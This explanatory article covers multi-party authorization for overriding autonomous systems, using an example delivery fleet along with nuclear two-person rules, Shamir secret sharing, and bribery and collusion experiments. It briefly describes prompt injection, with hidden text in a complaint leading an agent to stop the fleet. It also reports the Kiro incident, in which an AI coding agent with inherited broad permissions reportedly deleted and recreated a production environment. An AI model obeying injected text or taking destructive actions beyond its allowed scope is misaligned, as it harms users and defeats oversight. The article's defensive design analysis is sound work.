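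As a University of Texas lecture also titled *The Confused Deputy* explains, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. The compiler did, but nothing checked whether the user did. The compiler was a deputy with both its own authority and the user's, and it wrongly used its own.

The same thing could happen at the delivery company. Operators might record tyre pressures with a maintenance program that is allowed to change any vehicle setting. An operator who entered the name of the cyclist-distance setting instead of the tyre-pressure field could then change a safety rule without involving a supervisor or the safety officer. The vehicle would accept the change because the program is allowed to make it.

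Hardy saw the case as an argument for capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry the right to use it. To change a setting, the operator would have to give the maintenance program a token for that setting, and an operator has no token for the cyclist distance. A company without capabilities can get much of the benefit by allowing an action only if both the program and its caller have permission for it.

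AI agents make delegation harder because it may be unclear who is really making a request. Ibrahim and Li describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that an agent later reads. For example, a supervisor might ask an agent to summarise customer complaints, one of which contains an instruction to stop the fleet. Checking the caller's authority would not prevent the stop, because the supervisor and the agent both have permission to order it. The supervisor would have needed to limit the agent's grant to reading complaints.

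### How delegation can defeat a two-person rule

The safety officer's overnight delegation has a serious flaw: the supervisor, who can already propose rule changes, can now approve them too.

The narrowing rule does not catch this because it compares a grant only with its parent, not with the authority the receiver already holds. The supervisor's delegated authority is no wider than the safety officer's, so the rule permits it.

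Separation of duties would stop a supervisor from approving their own change if the software compares the proposer's name with the approver's. But the supervisor could still delegate approval power to an operator, propose a change and tell the operator to approve it. This would pass the check because two people acted, even though the supervisor chose the approver.

A stronger rule looks at everyone through whom the authority passed. For each required approval *i*, let C*ᵢ* be the set of people in its chain, from the person to whom the company's rules gave the power to the person who finally used it. Two approvals count separately only if their chains have nobody in common:

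C*ᵢ* ∩ C*ⱼ* = ∅ for every pair of approvals *i* ≠ *j*

In the example, the proposal's chain is {supervisor} and the approval's chain is {safety officer, supervisor, operator}. The supervisor appears in both, so the software refuses the change. The chain must also include whoever runs a software agent, or the supervisor could propose a change and have an AI assistant approve it. (It should not include the board that wrote the rules, because then every chain would overlap and no change could ever pass.)

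The software has to apply this test when people approve the change, because a test applied only when the safety officer delegates would miss an operator who receives the approval power on Monday and becomes a supervisor on Tuesday. Ibrahim and Li's model can require several people to authorize a delegation before it takes effect, but its basic language has no general way to count approvers, so a company using it would have to build this test separately.

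The stronger rule makes urgent changes harder. If one supervisor stands in for the safety officer, only the other can propose a change, and at 3 a.m. that supervisor is probably asleep. The safety officer could delegate to a senior operator instead, which formally keeps the chains separate, but an operator might not refuse a change proposed by the supervisor who writes the shift rota.

### The Kiro incident

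A dispute at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, involved overly broad delegation and the lack of a second approver. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to GeekWire's account of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

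Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* also relays employees' accounts that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

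Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company neither confirmed nor denied the central allegation, that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

Amazon and the employees disagree more about blame than about how the agent got its authority. Neither disputes that an engineer's role had excessive permissions, and the employees say Kiro inherited them. The narrowing rule would have allowed this, since an exact copy of a grant is a subset of it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, but that doesn't make the delegation sensible, because an agent rarely needs all of its user's permissions. Kiro's default request for authorization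 would not have supplied a second approver if the engineer who started the agent also answered the request.

The incident is only partly comparable to an override, because Kiro was changing a cloud service and nobody was trying to stop or redirect an autonomous system. The incident is relevant because a person's authority passed to a software agent, as it would if a supervisor let an agent manage the vehicles.

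Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by AI agents. If the reviewer could be another AI agent run by the same engineer, the review would not add a second person.

In March 2026 Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that after outages on its shopping site, Amazon had added a further approval rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune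 (2026), the Financial Times had seen an internal meeting document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting.

If Amazon's account of the wiki error is correct, narrower permissions for the AI tool would not have prevented it, because the engineer kept the authority and relied on the tool's judgement. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake, but only by checking the advice against a source other than the wiki.

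Kiro's own developers have since described a more limited delegation, in which an agent investigates faults in their live service and an engineer decides what to do (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). In one case the agent produced a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a night-time alarm. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. This is one team's account of its own product, but the division of work would suit many control rooms, as long as nobody has to wait for the diagnosis before stopping a vehicle.

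In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for individual AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than the engineer who uses it, and the log can show which of them made a change.

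## Requiring several people to approve

The simplest form of multi-party authorization is a two-person rule. If the delivery company requires one particular supervisor and the safety officer to approve every rule change, no rule can change while either of them is asleep. A *k*-of-*n* threshold avoids this by authorizing more people than must approve a change. Under a two-of-three rule, for example, the company could authorize both supervisors and the safety officer, and any two of them could approve a change.

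### Order, timing and the power to refuse

In sequential approval, the request reaches the second person only after the first has agreed. Suppose the company's three approvers would take 20, 45 and 180 seconds to answer. If the software asks all three at once and needs two approvals, it has them after 45 seconds. If it asks the two fastest in turn, approval takes 65 seconds, and if it starts with the slowest, approval takes at least 200. Sequential approval suits rule changes, because the second reviewer can check the first one's work, but it is poorly suited to anything urgent.

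Simultaneous action requires both people to act within a short period. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes missile launch keys placed so far apart that one person cannot turn both in time, so someone who steals both keys still needs a second person. In software, a time window is much weaker evidence that two people took part, because a thief with two stolen logins can submit both approvals from two laptops.

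The second party's power also varies, since some rules require their agreement (concurrence) and others require only that they be asked (consultation). The U.S. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) uses both. When the authorized procedures don't adequately cover a fault in a loaded nuclear weapon system, the responsible command must consult three other offices. If the command wants to do prohibited maintenance, it must request approval from the Air Force's weapons safety division.

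Consultation still leaves one person able to act alone, because a supervisor intent on misusing the override can ignore the colleague they consult. It can still help, since the colleague may know something useful or raise the alarm.

Any of these forms can fail if the approval isn't tied to an exact action. Suppose the safety officer agrees to reduce the distance vehicles keep from cyclists to 1.4 metres, and someone edits the figure to 1 metre before the change goes out. Two people approved the original figure, but the vehicles receive the edited one. The software should cancel existing approvals whenever the request changes.

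### Dual authorization in computer systems

NIST, the US standards agency, includes a two-person rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, AC-3(2), requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands, which each organisation chooses. The rule is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty so that any two people have less opportunity to collude.

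The same catalogue has separate dual-authorization controls for deleting backups and wiping storage media. Another, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, covers moving or deleting audit records. Two-person approval suits these actions because they are hard to reverse, rarely urgent, and useful to an intruder.

NIST's text, as reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, calls for system changes to involve two qualified people with the expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. At the delivery company, the second person would need to read the new setting in the software itself, because the request form shows only what somebody intended.

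NIST has changed its advice on dual authorization in emergencies. In older wording that Tenable still reproduces, organisations do not require it when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under Revision 5.1, they need only consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. This leaves room for a second approver on an emergency stop, which makes sense if the stop could itself hurt people, but it gives less protection against a manager who wants two people to approve everything.

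Two-person approval is easy to confuse with two-step login. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space systems, lists a requirement for "dual authentication" before a spacecraft carries out any command with unrecoverable consequences. Such commands deserve a higher threshold, but one operator working alone could satisfy some readings of the term with a password and a hardware token. The corporation's separate two-person rule, in *AC-3(2)*, is clearer because it requires two authorized people to be present for all access and actions.

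### The nuclear two-person rule

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never otherwise. The two-person rule helps meet the second requirement but makes the first somewhat harder to meet.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task. The second person watches the work as it happens, and so can catch wrong acts that a signature beforehand would miss. U.S. Air Force rules also require team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong act.

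The U.S. Air Force restricts who can pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls entry to a restricted zone cannot pair with someone inside it. In some maintenance work, two locks secure a door and no team member may know both combinations. The Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) likewise bars any individual from having access to a set of codes or coding devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

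The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person concept than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the concept as designed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 wording is that it should "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Department of Defense likewise accepts that its safety measures give no absolute assurance against an unauthorized act.

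Personnel may depart from the safety rules in an emergency, but even then they may not fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The exception therefore doesn't cover the act that the rules most need to prevent. The delivery company could likewise let one person move a vehicle out of a fire, but always require a second approval to loosen a safety limit.

### Secret sharing

A rule requiring several approvals works only if people follow it and the software counts the approvals correctly. Cryptography can instead build the requirement into the key that permits the action. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it, but fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

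Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. In Shamir's scheme, each scientist needs one piece of data, no larger than the secret.

To share a secret number D, choose a prime number *p* larger than both D and *n*. Then choose random coefficients for a polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

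q(*x*) = D + a₁*x* + … + a₍ₖ₋₁₎*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Person 1 receives q(1), person 2 receives q(2), and so on. Any *k* of these points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, which is q(0).

For a two-of-three rule, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the code that restarts the fleet is 7, the prime is 11 and the random slope is 3, so q(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, this gives 10, 13 and 16. Each person receives the remainder after dividing one of these by 11, so the pieces are 10, 2 and 5. The first two people can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from the first piece gives the code, 10 − 3 = 7.

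The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. For every possible code from 0 to 10 there is exactly one slope that fits, so all eleven codes remain equally likely. (A real code would be vastly longer, since anyone could try eleven.)

Shamir recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1 for protecting keys. With two-of-three, if the company loses one piece and a thief copies one of the other two, the company can still recover the code but the thief can't. Shamir also warned that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto, which can paralyse the group. Any *n* − *k* + 1 people can block an action by refusing, so two of the three could block a restart.

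Senior people can hold more pieces. In Shamir's example, a company president has three, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. Signing a cheque takes three pieces, so the president can sign alone. That may be what the company wants, but anyone who steals the president's pieces can sign too.

When somebody leaves, the company can use a new polynomial to issue new pieces of the same code. Old pieces can't be combined with new ones, so a thief can't recover the code by collecting pieces from different sets over the years. But two former supervisors who both kept pieces from the same old set could still recover it, because the code hasn't changed. To shut them out for certain, the company would also have to change the code in the vehicles.

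The scheme is also vulnerable when people combine their pieces. Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds the key, uses it and destroys it. If someone tampers with the device so that it keeps a copy, that person can act alone from then on. Secret sharing also can't help if a false report persuades two honest people to combine their pieces.

### How much a threshold helps

Suppose each approver has a probability *p* of being compromised, meaning that their approval is available for a wrongful action because of malice, theft, coercion or deception. If the approvers are independent, the probability that at least *k* of *n* are compromised is:

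P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. If *p* is replaced with *r*, the probability that each person can be reached, the same formula gives the probability that at least *k* approvers can be reached.

For illustration, let *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.9. Under a two-of-three rule, the probability of misuse is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The first term covers the three ways that exactly two people can be compromised, and the second covers the case in which all three are.

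| Rule | Enough approvers compromised | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| One of three | 0.0297 | 0.999 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.81 |
| Either supervisor plus the safety officer | 0.0002 | 0.891 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.972 |
| Three of three | 0.000001 | 0.729 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.991 |

Two-of-three makes misuse about 34 times less likely than relying on one named person does, and the company is more likely to find enough approvers. Compared with two-of-two, it triples the probability of misuse but cuts the chance of being unable to get approval from 19% to 2.8%, which would be a very good trade-off for most companies.

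The company currently requires a supervisor to propose a rule change and the safety officer to approve it. This is slightly safer against misuse than two-of-three approval, but it is unavailable about four times as often because nobody can stand in for the safety officer.

The 90% reachability figure is optimistic, because each supervisor is off duty for most of the week and can be reachable that often only by answering the phone at home. The figure also doesn't account for response time, so the table counts an approver who answers after four minutes as available.

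### Common-cause failure

The low misuse figures depend on the approvers failing independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that makes several of them fail at once, such as a false map on everyone's screen or an order from a boss they all fear.

Suppose a tenth of each person's 0.01 probability of compromise comes from an event that hits everyone. The shared event then has a probability of 0.001, and each person has a separate probability of 0.009. Under two-of-three, misuse becomes possible if the shared event occurs or, failing that, if at least two people are compromised separately:

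0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

This is about four times the earlier figure of 0.0003, even though no individual approver has become less trustworthy. Stricter rules lose even more of their advantage. The probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00108 for two-of-two, and about a hundredfold for three-of-five, from 0.00001 to 0.00101. Adding approvers cannot bring the probability below 0.001, because the shared event compromises them all. At that point, the company would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause than by hiring a sixth approver.

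Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, lists the beta-factor model in a handbook on assessing risk. The NRC also reports from experience that an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a safety deficiency. Its models mostly concern equipment such as pumps and valves, so they support the form of the calculation but don't establish whether the delivery company's shared fraction is a tenth or a half.

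Shared events can make people unreachable too. Suppose each of three people has a 0.1 probability of being unreachable, and a tenth of that comes from something like a phone outage that affects all three. The probability of reaching at least two of them falls only slightly, from 0.972 to 0.967. The probability of reaching at least one falls from 0.999 to 0.989, so the company would be unable to reach anyone about eleven times as often. Emergency stops usually require only one person, so adding a second means of communication would help them more than adding a fourth person.

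Honest mistakes spread between people in a similar way. Song and Kim (2025) note that human errors become dependent when the same experience, stress or interface influences several actions. A widely used method called THERP estimates the probability of a second error after a first as *d* + (1 − *d*)*e*, where *e* is the ordinary error probability and *d* is the degree of dependence. It sets *d* at 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If *e* is 1%, even low dependence raises the probability of the second error to about 6%.

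Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these percentages have no documented basis, although analysts have used them for over four decades. In their preliminary data from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different areas of the screen. That result rests on only eight pairs of actions, and each student performed both actions in a pair, so it is at best weak evidence about two separate approvers.

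### What makes approvers independent

Having approvers work for different employers helps most against pressure from above. If both supervisors report to the same operations director, the director may be able to get two approvals as easily as one by threatening their jobs. The company could give the second approval to someone at an outside safety firm, whom the director can't dismiss. But the outsider will know less about the vehicles and probably take longer to answer, and a firm that wants its contract renewed isn't wholly independent.

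Separate displays help approvers catch faulty or falsified data if the displays use different sources. If a mapping error shows an open road as closed, a second approver might notice the mistake by checking the vehicle's camera feed, but not by looking at the same map on another monitor.

The approvers' devices matter because an attacker with malware or a stolen administrator password can supply several approvals at once. Two phones with the same remote-management software may share a single point of failure. The hardware keys discussed earlier work better, as long as no single person can issue replacements for both keys.

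Approvers' information is the hardest thing to keep separate, because somebody has to explain why the action is needed. If the safety officer reads only the supervisor's summary, the officer is mostly checking the supervisor's account. A second approver could look up the incident records directly before a rule change, or phone somebody at the scene before a road closure. These checks take time, so thorough independence suits decisions that can wait.

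The Air Force's missile rules separate information in another way. One member of a two-officer launch crew may sleep on duty, but both must normally be awake when anyone else is in the control centre. Certain commanders may visit while one officer sleeps, but only if they are the sole visitor, have passed the reliability checks, have never had access to the U.S. Air Force studies of unauthorized launch and don't know the current unlock values. The last two conditions presumably exist because a visitor who knew how to defeat the safeguards would face only one waking officer.

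### Different thresholds for stopping and restarting

A single threshold for every override would be simple, but it would treat a missed stop and a missed restart as equally bad. A better approach compares two harms for each action. Let W be the harm from taking the action wrongly and M the harm from failing to take it when needed. If one genuine need arises in the period to which the compromise probability applies, the expected harm is:

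W × P(enough compromised) + M × (1 − P(enough reachable))

With the figures above, moving from one-of-three to two-of-three lowers the first probability by 0.0294 and raises the chance of being unable to act by 0.027. One approver is therefore better only if M is more than about 1.09 times W. If genuine needs arise ten times as often, that threshold falls to about 0.11 times W. The calculation leaves out the delay when a second approver does answer, so it makes two-of-three look somewhat better than it is for urgent actions.

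M is usually far larger than W when stopping one vehicle, because a missed stop can kill a cyclist, while a wrongful one normally blocks a lane. One person's approval should therefore be enough. W is much larger than M when loosening a safety rule, since the old rule can stay in force overnight. The same is true of restarting the whole fleet after a fault, because a wrongful restart puts 200 defective vehicles back on the road, while a delayed one makes parcels late. The company currently lets the safety officer restart the fleet alone, and it would do better to require approval from two of the three senior people.

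US nuclear missiles already have thresholds that differ in this way. Both officers in a launch crew must authenticate an order before starting a launch command. Normally, at least two control centres must monitor each missile site and be able to inhibit a launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, the missile must wait at least 30 minutes so that others can notice the command and block it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately.

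The U.S. Air Force also plans for losing the ability to block a launch. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could monitor and inhibit it, personnel must lock the missile's safety switch in the safe position or insert safety pins. The design is sound, but the published rules are not evidence of how reliably it works in practice.

The delivery company could use a waiting period for some rule changes at night. At 3 a.m., a supervisor might propose a lower speed limit for icy roads, and the change would take effect after 30 minutes unless somebody objected. This avoids waking the safety officer every cold night. But it also treats silence as consent, so a malicious supervisor could get a harmful change through when nobody is reading the alerts. The company should limit the waiting period to changes that make the vehicles more cautious, and define those changes precisely in advance.

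### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a moving vehicle can make a situation worse, whereas inhibiting a missile launch leaves the missile in its silo. During a wildfire evacuation, 200 delivery vehicles halted across a city's main roads could trap people in their cars. W for a fleet-wide stop is then enormous, and under a one-of-three rule a saboteur needs to bribe or threaten only one of the three people to cause it.

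Raising the threshold to two approvals would make sabotage harder, but it would also delay a stop if the vehicles began driving into the fleeing crowd. Both harms are now large at any threshold.

Changing what one person can order is often better than changing how many people must agree. In a fleet of 200 vehicles, one operator could order any vehicle to pull off the road, and one supervisor could slow the whole fleet to walking pace, but halting all the vehicles immediately would require two people. Slowing the fleet gives the second approver time to answer. This won't help if a fault makes the vehicles ignore speed commands, so an operator still needs the power to halt a single vehicle without a second person's approval.

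The company might also raise the threshold only when stopping is unusually dangerous, for example after the city declares an evacuation. But a supervisor planning to misuse the vehicles could set the evacuation flag first, so that colleagues would need a second signature to stop the fleet. Setting the flag should therefore require two people or a message from the city.

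## Experiments on whether a second person reduces misuse and error

Economists and psychologists have tested whether two approvers decide independently, mostly through games in which students can earn money by taking a bribe or lying. Other researchers have observed pairs of people checking for unintentional errors. The two sets of results need separate treatment because a supervisor who would refuse any bribe might still overlook a faulty reading.

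### Two officials and one briber

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend a two-person rule, called the "four-eyes principle". Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

In each round of the game, a briber with 12 units of money could send some to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and deliver a favour, or accept it and do nothing. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from outsiders, who were other participants in some sessions and the charity Doctors Without Borders in others. Officials had a reason to deliver because they played ten rounds with the same bribers, who might stop paying an official who cheated them.

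When two officials shared the job, they first answered separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's answer and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The deal then went ahead only if both wanted it.

Lone officials completed 25% of possible bribery deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% when they split the bribe. If each official in a pair had independently agreed to 25% of deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25).

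The veto failed mainly because officials who objected to a deal at first later agreed to it. When each official received the full bribe, pairs initially disagreed over 32% of deals. Of those deals, 73% went through, although the objecting official could have stopped any of them by refusing again. When the two officials split the bribe, they initially disagreed over 39% of deals, and 53% of those went through.

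Even if every initial refusal had held, pairs would have completed about 24% of deals with full bribes and 22% with split ones, which is hardly better than the rate for one official alone. So discussion explains much of the increase in corruption, but officials in pairs also seem to have been more willing from the start, perhaps because each expected to share the blame.

Schikora sorted the pairs' messages into 132 statements. About 56% included an argument about how to keep the bribes coming or make them larger, and 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders. When someone raised the harm, the reply usually favoured cooperating with the briber, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

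Pairs were also better at bargaining. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units has a 15% chance of leading to a completed deal with one official and a 9% chance with two. For a bribe of 8 units, the chances are 56% and 72%. Pairs turned down small bribes, partly to extract bigger ones, and rewarded large bribes more reliably. A second approver might therefore increase the bribe needed to corrupt the delivery company's control room, but make a large enough bribe more likely to work.

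The experiment is a harsh test of a two-person rule. Both officials always stood to gain, nobody could lose a job, and participants earned about €14 on average. This resembles a case in which a thief has already found two supervisors willing to discuss a bribe. The results apply much less to an operator who wants to stop the fleet out of spite, because that operator has no money to share with a second approver.

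Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two other bribery experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption. When the requirement for two people to agree applied to offering bribes rather than taking them, it had no effect in a single encounter but reduced bribes in repeated encounters.

### Lying together

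A shared financial incentive can make a second approver an accomplice, even without a bribe. Suppose the delivery company pays both supervisors a bonus for on-time deliveries. One reports that a vehicle with an intermittent brake fault is fit to restart, and the other, who would lose the same bonus, confirms it.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied a simple version of this situation with students in Germany. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the reports matched, each player earned the number in euros, so two sixes paid €6 each. If they differed, neither earned anything. Pairs played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

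Nobody could tell whether a particular report was a lie, but honest players would match in one round in six. This makes it possible to estimate how often people lied. Let D be the share of rounds with matching reports, and let L be the chance that a second player who has not rolled a match reports one anyway. If nobody hides a genuine match, then:

D = 1/6 + (5/6)L, which gives L = (6D − 1)/5

Weisel and Shalvi tested 20 pairs under each of several pay schemes and had 36 people make both rolls themselves. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

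| Who played, and what the second player earned | Matching reports | Estimated lying after a failed roll |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players, in theory | 16.7% | 0% |
| One person making both rolls | 55% | 46% |
| A pair; the second player earned the same as the first | 81.5% | 78% |
| A pair; the second player earned €6 for any match | 76.5% | 72% |
| A pair; the second player earned €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
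| A pair; the second player earned €1 whatever happened | 41.5% | 30% |

Paying the second player a fixed amount cut lying by more than half, which supports excluding approvers from any bonus scheme that depends on what they approve. Second players on fixed pay still lied nearly a third of the time, purely to benefit their partner.

Changing the first player's pay had almost the same effect as changing the second player's, even though only the second player could complete a match. So a safety officer at the delivery company might still approve a doubtful restart to protect a supervisor's bonus, even if the officer's own salary is fixed. The company would do better to remove the bonus from both jobs.

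When both players earned the same, half of the second players made no effort to look honest and reported a match in all 20 rounds. They included all five whose partner reported only sixes and five of the other 15. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that one person's obvious lying can invite the other to lie, though the numbers are small.

When the main comparison was repeated in the United Kingdom, students again lied more when both players shared the gain. Doubling the payments made no clear difference. This is some evidence that people did not lie only because the sums were trivial, but the payments were a few pounds, far less than a bribe worth a year's salary.

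### How well the findings on lying hold up

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) pooled data from 123 experimental treatments involving 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% means that a group reported honestly and 100% means that it told the most profitable lie available, groups averaged about 36%.

Their data suggest that Weisel and Shalvi's original result was unusually strong. Across 32 treatments that used the same dice game with equal pay, second players reported a match in 52% of rounds, compared with 81.5% in the original experiment and the 17% expected from honest reporting. The 52% is also slightly below the 55% for people playing alone in the original experiment, although the later participants came from different places and sometimes faced measures meant to discourage lying.

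Pairs do lie together, but the evidence that they lie more than individuals is weaker. Leib and colleagues cite three experiments that found more lying in collaboration, but their own analysis covers only groups, so it can't compare them with individuals. Dishonesty research has also had a series of fraud allegations and retractions in recent years, so results that several teams have found deserve more weight.

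Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between groups whose members gained equally from a lie and groups whose members gained unequally. This only partly contradicts Weisel and Shalvi, because there could easily still be a moderate effect. The groups with unequal gains scored 9.9 percentage points lower on the scale, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points lower to 2 points higher.

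The category of unequal gains also combines treatments in which one partner earned extra from a lie with treatments in which one partner earned the same amount whether or not anybody lied. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiments, extra pay barely changed behaviour, while fixed pay changed it a lot. The meta-analysis therefore casts doubt on the idea that equal shares are especially corrupting, but it does not show that an approver's personal stake is harmless.

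Lying was about 17 points lower when it hurt other participants or a charity instead of the experimenter's budget, but the reduction was clear only when group members reported at the same time. When one person saw another's report before answering, as an approver normally does, the estimated effect was an increase in lying, though it was not statistically significant. The reduction therefore may not extend to the approval of overrides that could injure someone.

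People also lied less outside the laboratory. Groups scored about 13% on the scale in field experiments and about 47% in laboratories, and a gap of 27 points remained after Leib and colleagues adjusted for other differences. One likely reason is that laboratory participants sign up to earn money. Control-room staff have usually passed some vetting and have a reputation to lose, so the student results probably overstate how readily staff would join in a lie.

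Choosing the right people seems to matter. In one experiment that Leib and colleagues describe, the researchers sorted participants into rule followers and rule breakers. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, compared with 41% for pairs of rule breakers. A company would find the sorting harder, since job applicants know which answers an employer wants to hear.

Lying also tended to spread within pairs and grow slightly over time. In the dice game, pairs whose first player opened with a six scored 52% on the scale, compared with 20% for all other pairs. Some of those opening sixes were genuine, so the true difference between honest and dishonest starts may be larger. The delivery company's auditor could therefore examine the first few approvals by any new pair. Rotating the pairs, which NIST suggests as a guard against collusion, would also give them less time to form a bad habit.

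### When an approver becomes an accomplice

These results fit a simple condition. Suppose an approver knows that a request is wrongful. Agreeing is the more attractive choice when:

*g* + *r* > *m* + *qF*

Here *g* is what the approver gains, *r* is what the approver suffers for refusing (such as a colleague's anger), *m* is the discomfort of doing wrong, *q* is the probability of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. Giving *g*, *r*, *m* and *F* notional prices makes them comparable.

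A second person can shift the condition in either direction. Sharing a wrongful act may lower *m*, and *r* rises when refusal costs a colleague money. But *q* may also rise, because either person could confess, boast or make a careless remark. Schikora's game replaced the risk of punishment with a small fixed cost, and Leib and colleagues excluded experiments that punished lying. This literature therefore measures how people behave when *qF* is almost zero, whereas logs, audits and the threat of dismissal are meant to raise it.

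For example, a thief might offer the safety officer €2,000 to approve a rule change that sends jewellery vans down an unlit alley. Suppose dismissal would cost the officer €50,000, and ignore conscience and pressure from colleagues. On average, the officer would lose money by accepting if the chance of getting caught exceeds 4%. If the officer must split the bribe evenly with a supervisor, that threshold falls to 2%. Splitting reduced corruption in Schikora's game only from 47% to 42%, so a company shouldn't rely on it to prevent bribery.

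Stopping approvers from talking each other out of a refusal would give better protection. The company's software could collect both answers to a proposed rule change before showing either one, and treat any refusal as final until someone outside the pair had reviewed it. In Schikora's experiment, this would have roughly halved the number of corrupt deals, assuming the officials' first answers stayed the same. It would not stop two approvers who had colluded beforehand, and it would delay a good change whenever one approver misunderstood it.

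### Two people watching one machine

The experiments on error did not reward participants for mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight task. Participants had to follow a moving target, watch a map and respond when gauges entered a danger zone.

An automated aid announced most events and told participants what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and said the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, a "pilot" worked the controls while a "co-pilot" helped monitor and also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

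Pairs did not do statistically significantly better than individuals. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The published article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of 31%. If each member of a pair had missed events independently at that rate, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The aid's silence seems to have been a common-cause failure that led both people to relax at the same moment.

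An earlier experiment in the same report shows how strong that influence can be. Forty students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while forty students without one missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid worsened performance almost entirely on the events it missed, which are the cases where a human override is most valuable.

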